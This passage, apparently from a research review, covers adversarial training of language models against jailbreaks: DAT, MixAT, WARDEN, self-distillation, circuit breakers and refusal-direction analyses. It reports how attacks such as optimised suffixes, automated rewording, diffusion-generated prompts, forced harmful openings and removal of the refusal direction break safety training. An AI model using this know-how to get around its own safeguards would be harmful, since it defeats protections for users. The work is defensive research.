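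Most of the improvement came from training on both kinds of attack. Combining them in the same example blocked only three more requests on Zephyr and five on Llama 3, which could be due to chance. Adding optimised suffixes to a tenth of the examples blocked another three or four requests but made training take nearly eight times as long.

### Working backwards from a harmful answer

Rewording still starts from a list of requests, whereas Hu and colleagues start from the harmful answer and generate prompts that could lead to it. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it learns to predict what comes next. A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can generate many different prompts for a given answer.

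Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), used harmful answers to 100 requests. For each request, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights generated 1,000 prompts. The researchers ran these prompts on the model they wanted to protect, had an automated judge score the replies for harm, and kept the 16 most effective prompts. They then applied a version of CAT to the 1,600 prompts, with a penalty that kept the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

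They also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average loss when the prompts come from the diffusion model. If every loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\left|R_{\text{all}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural ones, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small, since two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$. Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes their distribution, so the bound does not strictly apply to the data they trained on.

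#### Results on Llama 3 8B

The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. The last column shows the share of requests each model answers in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The column before it also counts successes from repeating the unchanged request 1,000 times.

| Training | Optimised suffix | Automated rewriting | Random alterations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
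|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| MixAT plus optimised suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

The last two rows support the division into two kinds of error. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations protected the model from similar prompts but not from random alterations. CAT had the opposite weakness. DAT combines the two methods and resists both attacks fairly well. It answers far fewer of the harmless requests than the original model, but no fewer than CAT.

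DAT's lead over the other methods comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, the kind of prompt it trained on. Counting only the other four attacks together, the share of broken requests would be between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT, so these results don't show that DAT is better than CAT against them. How much DAT's lead matters depends on whether the diffusion model's prompts resemble what people actually write. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with requests in the past tense and in rarely used languages, but they didn't test either kind of attack.

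The overall rate also depends on how strong the attacks are. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, retested the released DAT model, and their attacks succeeded on 47% of requests, up from 36% in the original test. Their version of automated rewriting succeeded on 38%, up from 8%. For Qwen2.5 14B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the overall rate rose from 18% to 44%. DAT still did far better than LAT, which had a rate of 96% in the new test.

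### How many prompts, and how effective?

Hu and colleagues tested separately whether more prompts help and whether more effective prompts help. When they trained on one prompt per request, the diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time. With 16 different prompts per request, the rate fell to 22%, and the XSTest score stayed at about 0.4. They say they matched the number of weight updates across models, so the gain presumably came from the variety of prompts rather than longer training.

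To test whether more effective prompts teach a model more, they trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each request and another on the 16 least effective. The first model resisted the diffusion attack on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per request gave 46%, slightly more than training on the 16 least effective.

These figures are not comparable with the main table, where DAT resisted the same attack on 68% of requests. The ablations used different settings, and the researchers compared the two sets of 16 at equal levels of compliance on harmless requests. Both ablations report results only for the diffusion attack, so they don't show whether more prompts or better ones help against other attacks.

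Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must be natural text that would lead many models to a harmful answer. But they selected the prompts by how well they worked on one model, and an optimised suffix could also work well on that model. The experiment therefore shows that effective prompts teach more than ineffective ones. To test whether natural wording matters, researchers would have to compare natural and unnatural prompts that are equally effective.

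The 16 worst prompts out of 1,000 are also a very weak baseline. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues generated prompts with the same diffusion model, between 1.1% and 1.4% of them were blank. If the original set had blanks at the same rate, it contained 11 to 14 per request, and many of these could have been among the worst 16. A comparison with 16 random prompts would better show how much a developer gains by filtering.

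### Fresh attacks and learning attackers

MixAT protected models less well when its adversarial examples were generated once and reused. Dékány and colleagues tested this by generating all of them on the original model before training began. The share of requests that at least one attack broke rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr, though their main table gives 15% instead of 12.5%.

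On Llama 3, the counts are 21 broken requests and 10, a difference unlikely to come only from the choice of requests. But Dékány and colleagues also found that retraining and retesting most affect intermediate success rates, such as these. The result fits the min-max problem, which calls for new attacks as the weights change.

Evidence that varied adversarial examples help also comes from models that score text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Attack success is easier to define for these models than for a chatbot, because an attack on a ranking model works if it moves an irrelevant text above a relevant one. They trained the models on random typing errors, token swaps chosen with gradients, perturbed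 embeddings and inserted text. They report that combining these methods made the models more robust than any single method did, even against the attack that the single method was designed to counter.

Tamber and colleagues left paraphrases out of the combination because training on them had made the models only slightly more robust. This does not contradict the MixAT results, because these paraphrases were neutral rewordings that should receive the same score, whereas MixAT's rewordings were themselves attacks.

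Developers can go further by using an attacker that learns as the model improves. Something similar already happens when they train a chatbot with a reward model, because the chatbot may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues report that their adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit this way, and that chatbots trained with them were better aligned.

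Tamber and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Adv-RM, in which an attacking model learns to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly, and the reward model then trains on those answers. They say Adv-RM's developers did not test the resulting reward models against standard attacks. Neither project shows whether an attacker that learns would teach a chatbot to refuse better than fresh attacks from a fixed method would. None of these experiments compares attack prompts written by people with synthetic ones.

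### Giving hard examples more weight

Ordinary adversarial training averages the loss over a batch of attacks, so a few attacks that still work can get lost among many that no longer do. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN that gives the harder examples more weight. It leaves the search for attacks unchanged and replaces the average with the worst reweighting of the examples that stays within a set distance $\epsilon$ of equal weights. The resulting weight of example $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, is

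$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the hard examples. Suppose three attacks have losses of 1, 2 and 5. With $\tau = 10$, their weights are about 28%, 31% and 41%, fairly close to an ordinary average. With $\tau = 1$, they are about 2%, 5% and 94%, and the model trains almost entirely on the third attack. One version of WARDEN learns $\tau$ gradually along with the model's weights, and another calculates the best value for each batch.

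Recalculating $\tau$ for each batch helped most with models that were still easy to attack. With continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) on Mistral 7B, it lowered the average success rate over four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of simple harmless questions that the model answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr, the same change lowered the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The lower attack success rate on Zephyr may not be a real improvement, since a model that refuses about half of simple harmless questions will also refuse more attacks.

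More reweighting did not always help. On Mistral, the attack success rate was lowest at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 and rose at higher values, probably because the model then trained on too few examples. With one fixed setting, the rate was 53.6%, higher than without any reweighting.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on only 40 requests, using four types of attack: plain requests, prompts written by people, a genetic search over prompts, and optimised suffixes. When Dékány and colleagues tested a CAT model based on Llama 3, none of these four types succeeded on more than 7.5% of requests, but automated rewriting succeeded on 70%. WARDEN may well help against automated rewriting too, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in the training data.

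### Teaching more than one refusal

Many of these methods train the model to give one short refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that." Because each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, this teaches the model to begin and finish that refusal but gives it no direct practice at switching to a refusal after an answer has begun with "Sure, here is". CAT and DAT also make a particular harmful answer less likely, but the model can still comply in many other words.

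Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested how the DAT version of Qwen2.5 14B responds when its answer is forced to begin like a harmful one. They took 59 harmful answers that the original model had given to 30 requests and had the DAT model continue from the first few tokens of each. It almost always refused when no tokens were forced, but its direct refusals disappeared after eight forced tokens. It complied in only a small share of cases, but it often stopped or repeated the same token over and over.

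The model seems to have learned a particular sentence more than a general habit of refusing. Among 100,000 replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical. Training made the model's own stock refusal more likely but refusals in other words far less likely. The log-probability of generic refusals fell by an average of 45.5 per token, and each unit of decrease divides the probability by about 2.7.

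Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers from an unsafe opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after each possible opening can vary independently. In a real network, the same weights affect its behaviour after every opening, so training on one refusal may still improve recovery, but it isn't guaranteed to.

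#### Learning from its own clean answers

Their remedy, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), uses the model as its own teacher. A trainable copy, the student, receives a harmful request disguised by an attack, $\tilde x$, and writes an answer $y$. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the undisguised request $x$, which it would normally refuse. At every position in the student's answer, the algorithm asks which next token each copy would choose and moves the student toward the teacher. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is approximately

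$$L_{\text{ASD}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\theta_0$ are the teacher's weights, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "Sure, here is" and can either continue with instructions or turn to a refusal. If it gives these options probabilities of 90% and 10% while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%, the loss at that position is about 0.79. If the student moves to 50% and 50%, the loss falls to about 0.09. The model thus practises turning back from openings that it really produces under attack. Earlier work, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute to Qi and colleagues, trained models on a fixed set of harmful openings followed by refusals.

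Only answers that a judge labels harmful contribute to this loss. A second term keeps the student close to the teacher on harmless prompts. Without this second term, Llama 3 refused every harmless request in XSTest after one round of training.

After each round, the student becomes the next teacher, and the researchers collect new attacks on it. The first set of about 228,000 attempts against Qwen produced 32,894 successes, and the last produced 11. The optimised suffix was the most successful attack at first, but after one round, diffusion prompts accounted for 2,290 of the 2,986 successes. This change is a good reason to collect new attacks each round, although the researchers did not train a model on a fixed set for comparison.

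The method can only be as good as its teacher. The researchers show that the student's and teacher's chances of eventually refusing differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the total difference between the two models over the rest of an answer. This bound is weak for long answers. An average difference of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K = 2$ and a bound of 1, which is already the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

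#### Results

The table compares ASD with DAT on 100 harmful requests. Its XSTest scores cannot be compared with those in the earlier table, because the two research groups obtained different scores for the same original model.

| Model | Training | Automated rewriting | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92% | 98% | 100% | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 0.500 |
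| Qwen2.5 14B | ASD | 3% | 11% | 14% | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DAT, then ASD | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 70% | 99% | 100% | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 0.424 |
| Llama 3 8B | ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0.440 |

ASD was much harder to attack than DAT on both Qwen and Llama 3. On Qwen, it also refused many more harmless requests, including 68% of those in XSTest that use a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 20% for DAT. On Llama 3, the two methods had similar XSTest scores. ASD's score of 8% on Llama 3 is probably a little low, because the researchers chose the seventh round of training for its low score on this test. The ninth and tenth rounds scored 14% and 16%.

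It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the new target answers, because the methods also trained on different attacks. On Llama 3, ASD trained on every type of attack in the test, and on Qwen it trained on all of them except repeating the plain request. DAT trained only on diffusion prompts and perturbed embeddings. To isolate the effect of the target answers, the researchers also trained Llama 3 on the same attacks to imitate the teacher's full written answers. After one round, attacks succeeded on 51% of requests and the XSTest score was 0.404, compared with 98% and a score of 0.756 for a matched version of ASD. Imitation was safer but less helpful at that point, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

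After three rounds, attacks on the imitation model succeeded for only 2% of requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of harmless requests. The final ASD model looks far better, but its training also used a lower learning rate, an instruction telling the teacher to refuse, and several hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Imitation might have done better with the same changes.

ASD recovered from an unsafe start better than DAT on Qwen but not on Llama 3. On Qwen, it refused directly more often than DAT at every forced-opening length tested, from one to 16 tokens. On Llama 3, after eight forced tokens, DAT refused directly 16% of the time and ASD 6%, and both complied 9% of the time. But ASD had the lower overall attack success rate on both models, so better recovery cannot fully explain why it is harder to attack.

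## Does adversarial training change how a model represents harm?

When an adversarially trained model refuses an attack prompt, it may have recognised the disguised harm, or it may just refuse more readily. Attack success rates don't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers look at the model's activations. They need a careful baseline, because the activations of models without adversarial training already separate harmful from harmless requests well, and some of that separation comes from the wording of the test prompts.

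### The refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses a refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that removing it makes a safety-trained model answer many harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

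Researchers remove the refusal direction in different ways, which makes success rates for this attack hard to compare between studies. Some set a request's value along the direction to zero. Yu and colleagues found that harmless requests do not sit near zero on this scale in Llama 3. If harmless requests averaged 4 and harmful ones averaged 10, for example, setting a harmful request to 0 would overshoot the harmless range, and the model might still refuse or its text might get worse. Yu and colleagues therefore set the value to the harmless average in their attacks, which would be 4 in this example.

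### Separating harmfulness from refusal

A direction computed this way could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token that the chat template adds after the request to show that the model's turn comes next.

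When Zhao and colleagues left out these markers, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. The model processes the whole request before it reaches the markers, so the researchers suspected that the refusal signal forms mainly there.

To check this, they used the cases in which harm and refusal come apart. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. For the activation $h$ of each such request, they computed

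$$s(h) = \cos\big(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of requests that the model handled correctly. A positive score means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had positive scores, and harmless ones that it refused mostly had negative scores, so the activations there reflect harm. At the last marker the pattern was reversed, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers.

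Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests can cause refusals. At the best layer in Llama 3, the refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

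#### A test in which the two directions disagree

Both directions can produce refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.

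Adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 behaved similarly. This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request and that the refusal direction mainly affects how it replies.

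The comparison is slightly uneven. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to word the question differently for Llama 3.

A single harmfulness direction is also an average over different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted this direction from the model's representations of requests in the same category, the model answered "No" every time. It answered "No" 32% of the time when they subtracted the political campaigning direction instead, and 52% of the time when they subtracted the average over all categories. Adversarial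 training could therefore sharpen the model's representation of one kind of harm while barely changing the average.

### Do attacks hide the harm or only suppress the refusal?

A robust model would have to become better at recognising harm if attacks work by preventing that recognition, but if they only suppress refusal, it could become robust without any change in its concept of harm. Yu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that attacks prevent recognition, because successful attacks made the model's activations for harmful prompts more like those for harmless ones. But Zhao and colleagues point out that this measurement used the last position in the prompt, where activations mostly reflect refusal.

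They instead took successful attack prompts and checked whether the activations at the last token of the request were still closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The table shows how often this was true.

| Successful attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Ready-made prompt template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
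| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Optimised suffixes nearly always left the harm signal in place and suppressed only the refusal. Persuasive rewording often suppressed the harm signal as well, so a model may need different training to resist each attack.

The Llama 2 column probably overstates how well that model recognises harm. On a separate collection of real chatbot conversations, the same measure classed only 35.3% of the safe ones as safe. For the other two models, the measure missed many unsafe texts from sources unlike those used to compute the averages. On one moderation data set, it caught between 20% and 53% of unsafe texts, depending on the category. With a small number of examples from the right category, such as 50, it caught at least 83% in every category. The models seem to hold information about many kinds of harm that a direction computed from a narrow set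 of prompts misses.

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three such automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, none of them adversarially trained. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested the directions on 100 goals from another collection. Harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones over successive turns. Removing the earlier turns or merging them into a single message generally made the two harder to separate.

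Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Their conclusion fits what Zhao and colleagues found for suffixes, but their evidence is only correlational. They acknowledge that later turns may be easier to classify because the attacker asks for the harmful content more openly. They also used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a stand-in for a refusal direction. It overlapped only weakly with the harmfulness directions, but successful and failed attacks may differ in more than refusal.

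They also found that the three attacks gave fairly different harmfulness directions, and that a direction from one attack usually worked less well on another. They cite Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), who studied five conversations with one model and found that the activations for its final reply moved towards the harmless region as such an attack went on. This does not contradict the finding about the prompts, because a model might represent a conversation as harmful and its own answer to it as harmless.

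### What remains after training a model to comply

Fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers quickly removes refusals. Zhao and colleagues did this with 50 to 400 examples and then measured the harm signal on new harmful requests. The models complied with these requests, but the signal at the last token of the request hardly changed. A refusal direction computed after fine-tuning still caused refusals when the researchers added it to harmless requests, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

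The way the compliant answers were produced may have favoured this result. The original model wrote them in response to harmful requests while its refusal direction was subtracted, and it was then trained on them. A model trained on such answers may learn little more than to leave out its refusal signal.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used existing harmful answers instead to fine-tune six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fitted a linear probe to each original model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single collection, then applied the unchanged probe to the same prompts in the fine-tuned model. They measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

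After the models were trained on 100 harmful examples, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. In 67 of them, it beat a classifier that uses only the words in a prompt, which reached 0.834 to 0.846. The probe therefore still mostly scored harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores themselves shifted a lot. With the original cut-off between harmful and harmless, the probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the combinations, when guessing would be right half the time.

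After fine-tuning, a probe can still score harmful prompts above harmless ones but classify them wrongly. As a hypothetical example, if harmful prompts score 6 to 9 and harmless ones 1 to 4, a cut-off of 5 separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 5, the harmful prompts still score higher, but all the prompts fall below the cut-off and the probe classifies them as harmless.

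The larger shift that Lee and colleagues found qualifies the finding that the harm signal hardly changes. However, they took their activations from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal, and they used different models and training data. Any of these differences could explain the larger shift. Choosing a new cut-off from harmless prompts alone recovered some of the lost accuracy, raising the average for Llama 3.1 from 60.2% to 71.3% on prompts not used in the fitting.

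### How much of the separation exists before safety training?

Lee and colleagues also fitted probes to three base models and to the chat models built from them. They gave both models in each pair the same tokens and measured the probes' AUROC at four layers.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
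| OLMo 2 13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |

Most of the separation therefore exists before any safety training, and Lee and colleagues attribute the separation that remains after their attack to pretraining. The base models put 6% to 9% of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order and the finished models 2% to 5%, so post-training removed about half of the errors. AUROC rose by only 0.026 to 0.043 because it was already close to its maximum of 1.

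Some of that may come from the chat template, which was applied to both versions although base models usually see little text in that format during training. The finished models also have a refusal signal at the end of the prompt that a probe could use. Either way, to support the claim that adversarial training sharpens a model's concept of harm, a study has to show a gain beyond what ordinary post-training gives.

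The choice of prompts can hide changes in how a model represents harm. Many studies take harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of blunt commands, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Lee and colleagues found that the word-based classifier scores 0.992 on this contrast, so a better representation could barely improve the result. Yu and colleagues used the same contrast to compute their refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues drew many of their prompts from the same two sources, but they also tested harmless requests containing alarming words, so their main result is unlikely to depend on vocabulary alone.

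In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 stages of Olmo 3 7B's training, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. They used seven categories of harm, with Alpaca as the harmless contrast. AUROC was about 0.9 even for the earliest networks, which had learned almost nothing. Even a network with random weights gives different words different activations, which is enough to tell two vocabularies apart.

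A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. AUROC at the early stages was lower on these prompts, between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during pretraining and was high after post-training. On this test, training does seem to give the model a concept of harm that goes beyond particular words.

A direction that classifies well does not necessarily control behaviour. Maruyama and Pace added directions from different stages of training to the finished model. The earliest directions made its text incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed its refusal rate as expected, and those from after post-training had a much stronger effect. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only modestly, which suggests that refusals also depend on signals other than harmfulness.

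### Latent adversarial training on Llama 2

None of the models in these experiments had gone through adversarial training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the effect of such training on Llama 2 7B. They compared the ordinary chat model with two versions that they had trained further with untargeted perturbations. One version was trained with perturbed embeddings, and the other with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbed the activations at the fourth layer.

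They paired harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones from Alpaca and subtracted the activations within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. The table shows the share of the variation that the top two directions explained.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Together |
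|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 49% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues call the LAT encoding more concentrated, but in an earlier summary they described it as more distributed. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The top two directions together account for much more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests than in the ordinary model. But most of the increase is in the second direction, so the encoding is further from being a single direction. The first direction is about ten times as large as the second in the ordinary model, and less than three times as large in the LAT model.

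These shares are hard to interpret as measures of how the model represents harm. A typical pair contrasts a request for hacking code with one for health tips, so the two requests differ in subject and style as well as harm. The shares would rise if LAT made harm stand out more, but also if it made the model represent other differences less distinctly.

Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts at four layers, and the two groups overlapped more in the LAT model. These plots show only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so the overlap does not necessarily contradict the paper's title. Harm could lie along a third direction and still be easy for a probe to detect. The researchers judged the separation by eye and reported no probe accuracy, so their results do not show whether LAT made harm easier or harder to recognise.

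#### Removing the refusal direction

They then removed refusal directions from the activations at every layer and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They computed each version's direction from 100 pairs of prompts at layer 14, and also tried some directions on the other versions. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Its own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
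|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | 20.4% (16.9–23.9) | 10.8% (8.1–13.4) |
| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1% (33.9–42.3) | 24.0% (20.4–27.7) | 13.7% (10.7–16.6) |
| LAT | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) | 25.8% (22.0–29.5) | 16.9% (13.7–20.1) |

Abbas and colleagues write that LAT did notably worse than ordinary safety training after each model's own direction was removed. The 3.5-point difference (16.9% versus 20.4%) has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A request-by-request comparison might be more precise, but Abbas and colleagues report only totals.

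The result in the last column is much firmer. In all three versions, removing the LAT model's direction lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 10 points more than removing the ordinary model's direction did. LAT therefore seems to have given a more accurate estimate of the direction that refusal depends on in all three. With the same direction removed from every version, the LAT model refused more often than the ordinary one, so it also became slightly more robust to a given attack.

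The experiment used one training run per method, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of requests. It also had no control model given the same extra training without perturbations, so some of the changes may come from the extra training. The paper doesn't report refusal rates with the directions left in place, so it is hard to say how much removing them reduced each model's refusals.

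### Why a cleaner direction can be easier to remove

An attacker who removes a direction has to estimate it first. Suppose refusal depends on the component of the activations along a direction $u$, and the attacker removes an estimate $\hat r$ that is off by an angle $\theta$. If both have length one, the share of the refusal signal that remains is

$$u^{\top}\big(u - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}u\big) = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

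If an attacker's estimate of the direction that controls refusal is off by 40 degrees, removing the estimated direction leaves 41% of the signal, while an error of 10 degrees leaves only 3%. If training brings the difference between harmful and harmless prompts closer to the refusal direction, an attacker who uses that difference as the estimate gets a more accurate one. A refusal direction that overlaps little with other features also helps the attacker, because removing it does less damage to the rest of the model.

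This may also explain why the model trained on perturbed embeddings still refused 38.1% of requests after Abbas and colleagues removed its own direction. It refused only 13.7% when they removed the LAT model's direction instead. So its refusals still depended on a single direction, but the model's own activations probably gave a poor estimate of it. The protection may be weaker than 38.1% suggests, because all three versions come from the same original model and an attacker could use a better direction from one of the others.

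A model is safer against this attack if its refusals depend on several signals, because removing one leaves the others. ReFAT aims for this by training the model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed. Yu and colleagues found that, after this training, removing the direction made Mistral 7B give harmful answers to 21.1% of requests, down from 85.6%, and Gemma 7B to 18.8%, down from 92.8%. With training that perturbed the embeddings instead, the rates were 67.2% and 64.4%.

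With the direction removed, the original Llama 3 opened in a cheerful, obliging tone and went on to help. The ReFAT version often opened in much the same tone but then declined, sometimes listing reasons. This suggests that the direction still affected how the ReFAT model's replies began but no longer determined whether it complied.

Yu and colleagues compared the activations for prompts with and without attacks only in the original models, not after this training. ReFAT may have spread refusal over several directions, or moved it to one that subtracting average activations does not find. Removing several directions at once or repeating the search for a direction that controls refusal would help distinguish these possibilities.

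Among these studies, only Abbas and colleagues compared representations before and after adversarial training, in one small model released in 2023. They measured the direction that controls refusal, using activations from the end of the prompt. None of these studies measured whether adversarial training changes the harm signal at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found it. Researchers could test this with few resources on existing models if they used harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording and compared the result with that of equally long training without attacks.

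## Can harmful representations be separated by training on them directly?

Adversarial training teaches a model what to write under attack, and any change in how the model represents harm is a side effect. A few methods change the representation directly. They run harmful text through the model and train the model to produce different activations, with little or no training on the wording of its answers. The methods differ on what the new activations should be.

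### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attackers can disguise a request in countless ways, but a model passes through similar internal states whenever it writes a harmful answer. If those states no longer lead to usable text, disguising the request should not work. Their method therefore trains on harmful answers and does not need examples of attacks.

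It uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, because a safety-trained model that sees the request may go into a refusing state instead. The other contains text on which the model should not change, such as ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, refusals. If $h$ is an activation in the original model and $h'$ the activation for the same text in the model being trained, the two losses are

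$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h'_{\text{harmful}},\, h_{\text{harmful}})\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \big\lVert h'_{\text{ordinary}} - h_{\text{ordinary}} \big\rVert_2$$

The two models start out identical, so the cosine between their activations is 1. Training lowers it until the new activation is at right angles to the old one, where the first loss reaches zero. In two dimensions, an activation at (4, 0) could move to (0, 4) or (0, −4). In a real model there are far more possibilities, and the loss is equally low for all of them, so a model that enters such a state often writes nonsense. The second loss is the distance that activations on ordinary text have moved. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

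Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The older R2D2 model, which was trained on optimised suffixes, averaged 31.7%, though it resisted suffix attacks better than Mistral with circuit breakers (7.8% versus 11.2%). Circuit breakers moderately increased Llama 3's refusals of ordinary requests from real users, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues also trained versions on one category of harm at a time and found that protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the training category.

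Later tests of circuit breakers were less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of embedding attacks from the original 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both. They noted that other models also fail this test, and that such attacks matter mostly for open models.

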